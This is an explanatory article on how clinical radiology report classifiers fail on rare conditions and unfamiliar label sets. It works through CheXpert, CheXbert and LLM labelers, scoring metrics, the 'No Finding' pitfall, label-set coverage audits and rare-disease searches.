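# Clinical text classifiers on rare conditions and unfamiliar label sets: how they fail and how to test for it before deployment

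## What a report classifier does and how it meets unfamiliar reports

A radiologist writes up a chest X-ray or CT scan as free text, usually with a *findings* section that describes the image and an *impression* that sums up what matters. A report classifier, or labeler, is a program that reads such a report and outputs which findings from a fixed list the report states. The label set, or taxonomy, is that list together with the definitions of its entries and any hierarchy among them. One widely used label set for chest X-rays has 14 entries, including pneumonia, fracture and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

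Developers trained most well-known classifiers on reports from one or two large American hospitals. Reports from elsewhere may be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they differ from the training data in ways that can make the classifier's measured accuracy no longer apply. The classifier still labels them in the usual format and without warning, so anyone who wants to use it at a new site has to look for failures.

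### What the labels are for

Many published report classifiers are built to label images. A program that learns to recognise pneumonia on X-rays needs a great many X-rays labelled as showing it or not. Labelling that many by hand is too slow, so researchers take the labels from the reports. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) labelled 224,316 chest radiographs from Stanford Hospital this way in *CheXpert*. In *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the labels used to train four image networks.

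Wrong labels can harm both the training and the testing of an image model, because researchers often use the same labels for both. The overview *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026) notes that the rule-based labels of one public collection, ChestX-ray14, turned out to be much less accurate than first reported. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public chest CT dataset. The new labels matched the old ones 96.4% of the time overall, but only 79.4% of the time for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes). When radiologists reviewed 99 of the disputed lymphadenopathy labels, they agreed with GPT-5.4 on 91.

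Researchers also use report classifiers to find patients for studies. *A systematic review of natural language processing applied to radiology reports* (2021) describes cohorts of patients with fatty liver disease, spinal fractures and, in one paper, any rare disease listed in two existing catalogues. Missed patients make a study smaller, and bias it if they differ from the patients who were found. In the pooled results of *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (2026), machine learning missed about three in ten eligible people, and about three in ten of those it selected were not eligible.

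The errors then carry over into the statistics. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) treats the extraction program's output as measurements with error and derives a correction for survival analyses. The correction works only if the data vendor reports suitable accuracy figures. Data-handling choices also affect the statistics. In *Large-Scale Large Language Model (LLM)-Assisted Report Mining for Elbow Tendon Co-occurrence Epidemiology* (2026), the 136 reports (1.3%) that the software failed to parse counted as negative, which may have lowered the prevalence estimates.

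A follow-up alert directly affects a patient's care. Lung nodules, small spots that are mostly harmless but occasionally an early cancer, are a common target for these alerts. In the US, 50–60% of patients whose nodule is found by chance do not get the follow-up that guidelines call for, according to *Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis* (2026). *Natural Language Processing-Assisted Incidental Pulmonary Nodule Evaluation Program* (Shenholz, Hod and colleagues, 2026) describes an Israeli programme in which keyword rules search CT reports for a phrase suggesting a nodule together with a phrase recommending further work-up. A thoracic oncologist looks at the images of every flagged patient, so the designers accepted false alarms and tuned the rules to miss as little as possible. Of 100 lung cancer patients who came through the programme, 48% had stage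 I disease, compared with 27% of 100 who came by ordinary referral. The comparison included only patients who had cancer and had reached treatment, so it doesn't show how many nodules the rules missed.

False alarms do more harm when alerts go straight to busy doctors. *The rules of actionable reporting* (2026) cites a study in which 46% of emergency reports would have qualified for an alert under the American College of Radiology's categories, and warns that doctors who get that many alerts may overlook the urgent ones.

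Hospitals can also use report labels to check image-reading AI after they have bought it. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, ran nine language models on the reports of 29,766 head CTs to assess a commercial AI tool that detects bleeding inside the skull. The language models often mistook scalp bruising for this bleeding. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the tool and the language models disagreed, and found 14% too ambiguous or incomplete to determine whether there was bleeding.

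Labeler errors in this use land on the image AI's score. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, of whom 10% had the disease, and a perfect image AI. Suppose the labeler finds all 1,000 true cases but also marks 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients. The answer key then holds 1,900 "cases", the AI detects 1,000 of them, and a perfect product appears to catch 53%. (The abstract ties that figure to a labeler that wrongly marks 5% of the healthy; the same arithmetic gives 69% there.)

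### One report through three designs

Consider a short invented report:

> Small right pleural effusion. Cannot exclude pneumothorax. Interval removal of PICC line. Heart size is stable. Free air under the right hemidiaphragm.

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and a PICC line is a long catheter that enters through a vein in the arm. Free air under the diaphragm often means a perforated stomach or bowel, which is an emergency.

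The CheXpert labeler, which Irvin and colleagues wrote for the Stanford reports, applies handwritten rules in three stages. In the first, *mention extraction*, it searches the impression for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled. "Pleural effusion", "pneumothorax", "PICC line" and "heart size" each map to one of the 14 labels. Free air has no label, so the labeler does not record it.

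In *mention classification*, the classifier checks each mention against rules that match the grammatical structure of its sentence, first for uncertainty, then for negation, then for uncertainty again. If no rule matches, it labels the mention positive. The order matters for "cannot exclude pneumothorax" because one of the negation rules matches "exclude". Without the earlier check for "cannot exclude", the mention would be labeled negative.

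*Mention aggregation* then settles each label for the whole report. One positive mention anywhere makes the label positive. Failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, one negative mention makes it negative. A label with no mention stays blank. (The entry "No Finding" has no phrases of this kind and depends on how the other labels come out.)

Counting unmatched mentions as positive is risky when the wording is unfamiliar. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that the rules detected the catheter in "interval removal of PICC lines" but not its removal, and labelled "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as positive for fracture.

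CheXbert, the classifier that Smit and colleagues built, replaces the rules with BERT, a language model of about 110 million parameters that had already been trained on medical abstracts and clinical notes. They added 14 small output layers, one per label. The model first learned to reproduce the CheXpert labeler's output on 190,460 Stanford reports, which required no expert labelling. It then learned from about 1,000 reports labelled by two radiologists, along with a copy of each that had been machine-translated into German and back to vary the phrasing. Even a version trained only on the rule-based labels did better than the rules in some cases. It recognised the misspelling "cariomegaly" (for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart) and the uncertainty in "cannot be entirely excluded", both of which the rules miss. The full CheXbert also labels the removed catheter correctly. It has no output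 layer for free air, and Smit and colleagues state that they did not test rarer conditions.

A large language model can classify reports from written instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a prompt that names 13 findings, includes the instruction "Only use diseases from this list", and asks for an empty list if the report contains none of them. The output again omits free air, this time because of one line in the prompt, which anybody can edit.

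Prompts also differ in whether they count uncertain findings as present. Wei and colleagues accept only findings that the report documents as present, so "cannot exclude pneumothorax" should yield no label. Yamagishi and colleagues, however, told GPT-5.4 to count possible and suspected findings as present. The table shows the output to expect from each design, based on its published rules, examples and instructions.

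| Sentence | CheXpert rules | CheXbert | Language model, prompt of Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small right pleural effusion | Pleural Effusion: positive | positive | listed |
| Cannot exclude pneumothorax | Pneumothorax: uncertain | uncertain | not listed |
| Interval removal of PICC line | Support Devices: positive (wrong) | negative | not listed |
| Heart size is stable | Cardiomegaly: uncertain | uncertain | not listed |
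| Free air under the right hemidiaphragm | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Developers can also fine-tune a language model by training it further on labelled reports. Wei and colleagues trained on 2,000 reports labelled by GPT-4o, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct labels and correct format. In *ChestPheNoT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 22,000 reports labelled by CheXbert, and had the models copy out the text supporting each label. CheXbert had itself learned from the CheXpert rules, so the 2019 label set passed from those rules to CheXbert and then to the new models. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that errors are passed on in the same way.

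### Scoring a classifier

A test compares the classifier's output with reference labels, which are treated as correct and ideally come from several expert readers. Here are invented counts for 1,000 reports and two labels.

| Label | Present, marked | Present, not marked | Absent, marked | Absent, not marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 285 | 15 | 15 | 685 |
| Fracture | 2 | 8 | 2 | 988 |

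*Sensitivity* (recall) is the share of reports truly carrying a label that the classifier marks with it: 285 of 300 for effusion, or 95%, but 2 of 10 for fracture, or 20%. *Specificity* is the share of reports without the label that it leaves unmarked, here 98% and 99.8%. *Precision* (positive predictive value) is the share of marked reports that truly carry the label, 95% and 50%; it depends on how common the finding is as well as on the classifier. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

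F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

That gives 0.95 for effusion and 0.29 for fracture. *Macro F1* averages the two scores with equal weight and is 0.62. *Micro F1* pools all the decisions (287 correct marks, 17 wrong ones, 23 misses) and is 0.93. Someone who saw only the micro F1 would not know that the classifier misses eight in ten fractures.

The same thing happens in real evaluations. *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift* (2026) used the CheXpert labeler to grade reports written by software. In one test, the configuration with the best micro F1 had 146 correct marks, of which 126 were for "No Finding", and eight other labels had an F1 of zero.

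Recent language models score well on label sets they have clear instructions for. On 100 CT-RATE reports that radiologists had labelled by hand, GPT-5.4 reached a macro F1 of 95.1%, compared with 93.8% for the dataset's original labels and 96.0% for a majority vote of three models. *Who labels best?* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.81 for rules, 0.92 for radiologists and 0.98 for the best language models on a single centre's CT reports on pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries). Neither result shows how well a model would perform at a hospital whose reports or definitions differ from those tested.

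### Four things that can change between training and use

Much of the evidence on such changes comes from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from 227,827 imaging studies, with their reports. The patients were seen in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, applied the CheXpert labeler and a similar rule-based tool to the reports. A radiologist also labelled 687 reports by hand, from a sample that deliberately over-represents the less common findings. These 687 reports are now a standard test set. CheXbert's F1 on them, averaged over positive, negative and uncertain labels, was 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the CheXpert rules and 0.805 for a radiologist.

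Report wording varies between hospitals and over time. One hospital's radiologists write "cannot exclude pneumothorax" and another's write "pneumothorax cannot be entirely excluded". At the Boston hospital, report templates changed over the years, and about 17% of reports had no impression section. In the 2026 audit of software-written reports, the CheXpert labeler marked 393 reports from one configuration as showing an enlarged heart, 293 of them wrongly, mostly because of phrases that describe a normal heart size. Testers can detect unfamiliar wording from the text alone, but they need local reference labels to find out whether it causes errors.

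**Different prevalence.** The prevalence of a label is the share of reports that carry it. Based on rule-based labels, pneumothorax had a prevalence of 9.2% in the Stanford data and 4.1% in the Boston data. The difference is larger for lung opacity in Wei and colleagues' data, where it appears in 17% of the training reports and 98% of one test set, though that set has only 50 reports. *Label shift* is a change in prevalence while the way radiologists describe each finding stays the same. A hospital can count the classifier's labels without any reference labels, but a jump in the count may come from different patients or from new errors. To tell which, the hospital needs either reference labels or an assumption about the classifier's error rates.

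The classifier's output will never show a condition that has no label, such as free air under the diaphragm. A plain search of the local reports may find it, but local readers have to check how many cases the search misses.

**A label whose definition has changed.** Some CT-RATE reports carried the lymphadenopathy label although they seemed to mention only small, nonspecific lymph nodes, which GPT-5.4 did not count as lymphadenopathy. Definitions can also differ over the word "stable". Yu and colleagues used reference labels that treat a finding described as stable as uncertain, but they instructed a second model, which judged the evidence, not to accept "stable" as a sign of uncertainty. The same report can receive different labels under the two definitions, so reading the report won't reveal the difference. A hospital needs to compare the written definitions, and then needs reference labels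 made under the one it wants.

In practice, these changes occur together. The CheXpert rules found mentions of an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it) with an F1 of 0.935 on Stanford reports and 0.462 on the Boston reports. Differences in wording may explain part of the drop. But the Boston reports were also sampled differently, and a single reader assigned their reference labels, so part of the drop may come from how that reader understood the label.

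Yu and colleagues come closer to separating the causes. They scored several classifiers on three sets of hand-labelled reports, counting only findings marked as present. The figures are micro F1, in percent.

| Classifier | Boston, CheXpert label set | Boston, other label set | NIH, other label set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert rules | 83.6 | 70.9 | 78.6 |
| CheXbert | 88.1 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 72.4 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
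| ChestPheNoT, 3 billion parameters | 84.2 | 81.3 | 84.6 |

With a new label set but reports from the same Boston hospital, the CheXpert rules lost almost 13 points and CheXbert lost 8. The samples of reports differ, and some of the loss reflects how Yu and colleagues merged labels to fit the other set, but a new label set can evidently lower scores as much as a new hospital can. The prompted model, Qwen2.5, scored about the same as before, but its score was already low, and it is old by the standards of late 2026.

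### The example hospital

Suppose a hospital produces 50,000 chest reports a year and is considering one of these classifiers. One condition its doctors care about, such as free air under the diaphragm or a rare lung disease, is present in 0.2% of the reports, which is 100 a year, or about two a week. A classifier that never marks the condition is right on 99.8% of the reports but has a sensitivity of zero. If the hospital wants alerts about that condition, the classifier's usefulness depends on how it performs on those 100 reports.

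The hospital first checks which conditions in its reports the classifier's label set leaves out, which labels had few training examples, and how well the labels translate into the ones it wants. It then compares how common each label is in the training data and in its own reports. These steps show which rare cases a local test set must contain, so it makes sense to take them before paying radiologists to label one. The hospital needs the test set before it turns to methods that flag unfamiliar reports, estimate accuracy without local labels, or have the classifier abstain and pass a report to a person, because it can't find out whether they work on its own reports without one. The hospital then decides whether to release the classifier. If it does, it monitors the classifier for as long as it stays in use.

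## Finding the conditions the label set leaves out

A report classifier's output for a condition outside its label set depends on its design, and in the worst case it marks the report as normal. Before deployment, a hospital can find many of the conditions missing from the label set by listing everything recorded in its own reports and comparing that list with the labels.

### What comes out when there is no label

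Most trained classifiers compute a score z for each label. A classifier that can assign several labels at once usually passes each score through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), which gives each label a separate probability. These probabilities don't have to sum to one, so they can all stay low. A classifier that must choose exactly one label usually applies the softmax function, which divides e^z for each label by the sum of e^z over all labels, so the probabilities always sum to one.

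Suppose a report mentions only free air under the diaphragm, and a classifier with three labels gives all three low scores.

| Label | Score | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | −3 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Fracture | −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax | −2.5 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

The classifier assigns no label if it uses sigmoid outputs and a cutoff of 0.5. If it applies softmax to the same scores, it labels the report as pneumothorax with a probability of 55%, only because pneumothorax is the least unlikely of the three labels.

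Sigmoid outputs are safer here, but they can fail too. "Free air" resembles the wording of some pneumothorax reports and could push that one score over the cutoff. When all the scores do stay low, the output looks exactly like the output for a healthy patient. (OOD scores are one attempt to tell the two apart.)

Free air probably appears many times in a large language model's training data, but the prompt may not allow the model to report it. The prompt that Wei and colleagues used has a closed list of findings, so a model that follows it strictly may return an empty answer. A model that follows it less strictly may return the nearest entry on the list, which again could be pneumothorax. An extra field for other findings allows the model to report the free air.

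### How "No Finding" hides a disease

CheXpert includes a label called "No Finding", which Irvin and colleagues meant to capture the absence of all pathologies. The labeler can check for only 12 pathologies, so it marks "No Finding" as positive if it has classified none of those 12 as positive or uncertain. The remaining label, "Support Devices", covers tubes, lines and pacemakers and does not count as a pathology.

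Consider another invented report, this time with a single abnormal finding:

> Endotracheal tube in satisfactory position. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Free air under the right hemidiaphragm.

The labeler marks "Support Devices" as positive because of the tube in the windpipe, marks "Pleural Effusion" and "Pneumothorax" as negative, and assigns no label to the free air. Because none of the 12 pathologies is positive or uncertain, it also marks "No Finding" as positive, even though the free air may mean the patient has a perforated bowel.

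The invented report in the previous section also mentioned free air, but "No Finding" was not positive because that report stated a pleural effusion as well. The rule therefore does the most harm when the unlisted condition is the only thing wrong. If a hospital used "No Finding" to decide which reports could wait, this patient's report would wait. If researchers used the labels to train an image model, they would be training it to treat this X-ray as normal.

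When Irvin and colleagues tested how well the labeler detects mentions, "No Finding" had the lowest F1 of the 14 labels, at 0.769 against an average of 0.948. Unlisted conditions may explain only part of the low score, because the labeler's rule also assigns "No Finding" when the labeler overlooks a listed pathology. In the Stanford training data, 16,627 studies (8.9%) carry the label. The MIMIC-CXR labels that Johnson and colleagues produced follow the same rule, as do the labels used in CheXbert's first round of training.

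Irvin and colleagues print a sample report to show the labeler working correctly. It contains two more unlisted findings: possible "chronic fibrotic change" in the lungs and mild degenerative changes in the spine. The labeler outputs nothing for either, which is correct given its 14 labels.

The way the labels were chosen makes such gaps likely. Irvin and colleagues had a radiologist review 1,000 reports, and chose 14 labels based on how common and clinically important they were. A condition present in 0.2% of reports appears twice in a sample of 1,000 on average, and the chance that it never appears is 0.998^1000, or about 14%.

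### How much 14 labels leave out

*Reconfigurable Radiology Labels Without Relabeling* (Delbrouck, Van Veen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current estimate of how often a label set leaves out a finding. The researchers, who work at the medical imaging AI company HOPPR, labelled the MIMIC-CXR reports with 58 labels. They found that 43% of the studies had at least one finding that CheXpert's 14 labels don't cover.

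If the example hospital's reports were similar, that would be 21,500 of its 50,000 reports a year. The classifier would not fail on all of them in a way that matters. The 43% counts every study with an extra finding, however minor, and many of these studies presumably also have a listed finding, which would keep "No Finding" from being positive. The figure also depends on the 58 labels, and a longer list would give a higher figure.

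Delbrouck and colleagues mainly wanted a cheaper way to change a label set. Adding a label ordinarily means retraining the classifier or running a language model over every report again. Their program processes each report once and stores its findings in structured form, and a separate dictionary assigns those findings to labels. A user can then add, split or merge labels by editing the dictionary and rebuilding the label table from the stored findings, without processing the reports again. Rebuilding the labels for 223,000 MIMIC-CXR reports took 196 seconds and incurred no fees, whereas they put the cost of relabelling the same reports with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at $6,600. A dictionary edit can only use findings that were stored the first time, so it can't recover a mention of free air that the program missed.

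They tested the labels on images with probes, small classifiers that predict a label from an image model's features. Probes trained on the new labels did as well as probes trained on the CheXpert labels on the findings that both label sets share. The new probes reached an AUROC of 0.78 on rarer, expert-reviewed labels that CheXpert lacks. Given a random X-ray with the finding and a random one without it, the probe scores the first higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

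So the extra labels correspond to something visible in the images, but an image test only indirectly checks a program that reads text. The AUROC mixes errors in the labels with the limits of the image model, and it doesn't measure what share of the findings stated in the reports the program extracted. A hospital that wants alerts from reports needs to measure that share on the reports themselves.

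A label set can also include a finding under a label too broad to pick it out. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected spoken interpretations of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, and extracted 59 findings. To compare these with CheXpert, they had to merge them into its 14 labels. They put both "infiltrate" and "reticular pattern" (a net of lines that can indicate scarring) under "Lung Opacity", and both pacemakers and catheters under "Support Devices". A hospital looking for patients with a rare scarring disease of the lungs would find them under "Lung Opacity", a label on almost half of the Stanford studies.

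### Auditing the label set against local reports

In a coverage audit, the hospital extracts every finding from its own reports, without limiting the search to a fixed list. It merges different names for the same finding and maps the findings to the classifier's labels. It then ranks the findings that have no adequate label by frequency and clinical harm, and decides what to do about each one.

**Extraction.** The audit should cover a full year of reports if possible. A random sample of about 1,500 has a 95% chance of including at least one report of a condition with a prevalence of 0.2%, but a single report is easy to dismiss as an oddity. The audit should also cover the full text of each report, because the CheXpert labeler uses only the impression, and a condition may be mentioned only in the findings section above it.

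Before language models were good enough, people did much of the work of finding missing conditions by hand. For *TextRay* (2018), reviewers read individual sentences from chest X-ray reports and mapped each to a finding. Of 959,000 studies, 596,000 had no positive findings. The mapped sentences fully covered 230,000 of the other 363,000. The remaining 133,000 studies, or 37% of the abnormal ones, had something in the report that the mapping didn't cover. Rare conditions are likely to be over-represented among these, because reviewers get to the common sentences first.

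A language model can now read every report. Delbrouck and colleagues' estimate implies a price of about three cents per report, so one pass over 50,000 reports would cost roughly $1,500. Hospitals that can't send reports to an outside company can run an open-weight model on their own computers, as Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) did at a Munich university hospital for *RadPRISM*. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to sort the reports of 203,602 chest X-ray examinations into 19 concepts, including catch-all entries such as "Bones: Other". The model also copied out the relevant words of the report for each concept. This is worth doing in an audit because it lets a reviewer check a finding without opening the report.

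Three radiology residents corrected the model's output on 200 of the reports. The median F1 over the labelled fields was 0.89, and the worst field scored 0.71. That is accurate enough to find out which conditions occur, but not to count them exactly. Because the residents worked from the model's output, they may have overlooked findings it left out. To find omissions, a radiologist should list the findings in a random sample of reports without seeing the model's list.

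When language models extract findings without a fixed list of labels, they produce far more names than there are distinct findings. *Med-AR* (2026), which trains an image model on labels that language models extract from reports, adds an open "other findings" field to a fixed schema. Most of the new labels were variants of one another, such as "chest_tube" and "chest_tubes". *Med-AR* standardised the formatting, then mapped labels with the same meaning to one agreed name.

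In *Med-AR*, several models extracted labels from the same reports, and many of their apparent disagreements were between synonyms or between a general term and a more specific one. Comparing the broader groups to which the labels belong helped separate these from real disagreements. An audit needs the same check, because a rare condition spelled six ways is counted as six separate conditions, each ranked too low. Merging too much is just as harmful. If "free air" is grouped with "pneumothorax", the audit won't show that the classifier has no label for free air.

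**Mapping to the label set.** Each merged finding then either has a label of its own, falls under a broader label, or has none. It is important to record the second outcome separately, since a broad label may be fine for research on lung opacities and useless for an alert. (Translating one existing label set into another raises further problems, because both sides then have definitions that can conflict.)

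The hospital can also check the "No Finding" rule by counting the reports that the classifier marks "No Finding" but in which the open extraction found something abnormal. A clinician then reads the ones with serious findings. This check probably takes less work than any other part of the audit, and its result is probably the first worth showing to the people who will use the classifier.

Frequency alone is a poor way to rank the findings, so the clinicians also grade each one by what could happen to the patient if nobody acted on the report, and how soon. In the Spanish collection *PadChest* (2019), only 14 studies (0.014%) reported dextrocardia, a heart that points to the right, and another 14 reported the Chilaiditi sign, a loop of bowel lying between the liver and the diaphragm. At that rate the example hospital would see each about seven times a year, and ranking by frequency would put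 both far below worn spines. The hospital's first few rows might look like this. The counts and grades are invented, except that free air is the hospital's 0.2% condition and the Chilaiditi count follows *PadChest*.

| Finding | Reports a year | CheXpert label | Harm if overlooked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerative change in the spine | 6,000 | none | low | out of scope |
| Reticular pattern | 900 | Lung Opacity (too broad) | moderate, over months | add a label |
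| Free air under the diaphragm | 100 | none | severe, within hours | send to a person now, add a label later |
| Chilaiditi sign | 7 | none | low | out of scope, but test the free-air search on it |

Adding a label means writing phrases for a rule-based labeler, collecting training examples for a model like CheXbert, or adding a line to a language model's prompt. Whichever classifier is used, the new label then needs testing on real cases, and a hospital with two free-air reports a week will take a while to collect enough. In the meantime, a simple phrase search can send every report that mentions free air to a reviewer. The search will raise some false alarms, for instance on "no free air" and on mentions of the Chilaiditi sign, which can look like free air on an X-ray. There are so few true cases that a reviewer can handle several false alarms for each one.

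A hospital can reasonably declare a finding out of scope as long as users know about it. It should write down which findings the classifier ignores and rename "No Finding" to something like "none of the 12 listed pathologies". The new name is clumsy, but it makes clear that the patient may still have a condition that isn't on the list.

### Searching for rare diseases by name

An open extraction shows which conditions the reports mention. A hospital that is already interested in rare diseases can also start from a catalogue of them. Dong, Suárez-Paniagua and colleagues (2023) did this in *Ontology-driven and weakly supervised rare disease identification from clinical notes*, using the Orphanet Rare Disease Ontology, an organised list of rare diseases and the relations between them. They connected it to the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a very large dictionary that links different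 names for the same medical concept, and obtained 4,064 rare disease concepts with many synonyms.

A program called SemEHR first searches the text for any of these names and uses rules to discard mentions that are negated or refer to a relative. Many of the remaining matches are false. For example, "HD" can stand for Huntington disease, but in hospital notes it more often means haemodialysis or "hospital day". A second program then checks whether each match is real.

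Training that second program would normally require experts to label thousands of matches. Dong and colleagues instead labeled matches with two rough rules. The matched text should be longer than three characters, which excludes most ambiguous abbreviations. The disease should also account for less than 0.5% of all matches, because a rare disease shouldn't come up constantly. Matches that satisfied both rules became positive training examples, those that satisfied neither became negative ones, and the rest were left out. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on a BERT model's numerical representation of each example in its context. Because the classifier uses context, it can also classify matches that satisfy only one rule.

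They developed the method on discharge summaries from the Boston hospital's intensive care patients (the MIMIC-III dataset), then tested it on radiology reports from the same dataset and brain scan reports from NHS Tayside in Scotland. The table gives precision and recall, in percent, for linking the text to the right UMLS concept.

| Method | Boston radiology, precision / recall | Tayside brain scans, precision / recall |
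|---|---|---|
| SemEHR alone | 26.7 / 100 | 26.9 / 94.9 |
| With a filter trained on discharge summaries | 54.4 / 92.5 | 56.3 / 91.1 |
| With the two rules only, tuned | 87.5 / 92.5 | 56.8 / 94.9 |
| With a filter retrained on the new reports, tuned for recall | 81.5 / 100 | 58.1 / 94.9 |
| With a filter retrained on the new reports, tuned for F1 | 89.1 / 92.5 | 75.3 / 88.6 |

The filter saves reviewers a lot of work. In a sample of 1,000 Boston radiology reports, SemEHR proposed 198 matches, of which 53 were correct. When tuned for recall, the filter kept all 53 and only about a dozen wrong ones. Retraining on the new type of report helped in both places and needed expert labels only for the tuning.

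The recall figures are much weaker evidence than they look. The annotators judged the matches that SemEHR had proposed, so most diseases it overlooked were not counted. In the Tayside sample the annotators did notice four mentions it had missed, which is why its recall there is 94.9%. Dong and colleagues also tuned the rules on the same annotated matches they used for testing, which inflates the scores in the tuned rows. The table covers only the step from text to UMLS. The paper's links from UMLS concepts to Orphanet diseases were right for 88.4% of the distinct concepts checked, and the F1 on the discharge summaries fell from 86.1% to 71.7% when that step was included.

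A single bad dictionary entry can ruin the search for a disease. The pipeline's version of UMLS listed "microcytic anaemia", a common condition, as a synonym for a rare inherited iron deficiency, and every case of the rare disease it reported in the discharge summaries was wrong. For retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease abbreviated "RP", 8.2% of the reported cases were correct, compared with over 90% for rheumatic fever. Precision averaged across diseases would hide these differences, so a hospital should read a few matches for each disease it cares about.

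Later work replaces the trained filter with a language model. *A hybrid framework with large language models for rare disease phenotyping* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) ran SemEHR on 200 discharge summaries from a newer release of the Boston data, then gave each match and its surrounding text to a small language model, which decided whether the patient had the disease. SemEHR alone had a precision of 34%, a recall of 85% and an F1 of 0.49. With Meta's LLaMA3-8B and a few worked examples in the prompt, precision rose to 71%, recall fell to 80% and F1 rose to 0.75. Without the examples, F1 was 0.68, and adding background information about the diseases to the prompt did not raise it.

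The models in that test had at most 8 billion parameters and are now old, so a current model would probably filter better. But it could not raise recall above 85%, because a filter only removes matches. To find the diseases that the dictionary search missed, a model has to read the full text, as it does in open extraction. Wu and colleagues tested discharge summaries, which average about 1,700 words and often state diagnoses outright, so their figures may not hold for short radiology reports.

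For the example hospital, a catalogue search would be useful for the rare lung disease but probably useless for free air, which is a sign of many illnesses and not a rare disease. The open extraction should catch both. Running both methods also gives a rough check on each, since a disease that only the catalogue search finds is a known miss for the extraction.

### What an audit of reports can't find

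Radiologists don't write down everything they see. *TextRay* gives the example of an X-ray that one radiologist might report only as "No acute disease" while another describes an enlarged heart and degenerative changes. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels that readers assigned from the images with labels that other readers assigned from the reports. Across 650 studies, the image readers' final labels had a pleural effusion in 20.9%, while the two report readers found one in 14.2% and 14.3%. Some of the gap may be disagreement about faint effusions, but whatever the cause, a program that reads only the text can't recover those cases.

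Other reports describe a disease without naming it. A radiologist may write "reticular pattern at both bases" and leave the diagnosis to the lung specialist, whose letter is in a different system. The audit will list the pattern, but someone with clinical knowledge has to recognise which rare diseases could cause it. Dong and colleagues suspect something similar in their data, where billing codes indicated some rare disease cases that the text search had missed.

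A condition may also be absent from the year the hospital audits. One that occurs once a year on average has a 37% chance of not occurring in any given year. A new disease will be in neither the old reports nor the catalogues, which Dong and colleagues name as a limit of their method. The hospital therefore has to repeat the extraction from time to time, and can add conditions that its specialists consider possible but no report has mentioned.

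If the hospital audits the label set with the same language model that it plans to use as a classifier, a phrase that the model misreads will cause the same error in both tasks, and the audit will report no gap. Using a different model for the audit makes that less likely, and the radiologist who reads a random sample without seeing any model's output can catch errors that the two models share.

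## Checking the labels that had few training examples

A classifier can miss a condition that has its own label if its training data included too few reports of that condition. Users are less likely to notice this than a missing label, because they see a condition such as free air on the label list and assume that the classifier detects it. The problem also occurs outside medicine. AIhub (2023) shows worse performance for categories with fewer training examples in all four of the general language tasks it covers.

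### Why a label fails when it is rare

Suppose the example hospital adds a free-air label and trains a classifier on 10,000 of its own reports. If free air has a prevalence of 0.2%, 20 of those reports mention it, while perhaps 3,000 mention a pleural effusion.

Training adjusts the classifier to lower its loss. If the classifier gives a label the probability p, the loss is −ln p when the report carries the label and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't, averaged over all reports. A classifier that ignores the text and always outputs a label's prevalence has a loss of 0.61 for effusion and only 0.014 for free air. Perfect recognition would reduce either loss to zero, so learning to recognize effusion can lower the loss about 42 times as much as learning to recognize free air.

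Twenty reports also contain few ways of wording the same finding. If they all use "free air", the classifier may not recognise "pneumoperitoneum", the medical term for the same thing. Blanchard, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *A Keyword-Enhanced Approach to Handle Class Imbalance in Clinical Text Classification*, looked at what a neural network had learned from cancer pathology reports, which describe tissue samples. They scored every two-word phrase in the training text for each label. For the pituitary gland, which had plenty of examples, "adenoma pituitary" scored 0.91. For the cornea, which had few, the highest-scoring phrase, "orbital eye", reached no more than 0.10, so the network had learned that these reports were about eyes but not which part of the eye.

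A cutoff that suits common labels can be too high for rare ones. If the probabilities are well calibrated and the cutoff is 0.5, the classifier marks free air only when a report's wording is at least 499 times as likely in reports with free air as in reports without it. For effusion, the wording only has to be 2.3 times as likely. Lowering the cutoff for free air to 0.1 reduces the required ratio to 55, but the hospital needs positive reports that it kept out of training to choose that cutoff well, and it has hardly any.

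Labels copied from an older tool include its errors, which do the most damage when true cases are rare. Suppose the tool finds all 20 reports of free air but also marks 0.5% of the 10,000 other reports, perhaps because it misreads "no free air". The label then has 50 wrong examples and only 20 right ones. Comparing several tools may not reveal such errors because, as *Med-AR* warns, the tools may share them.

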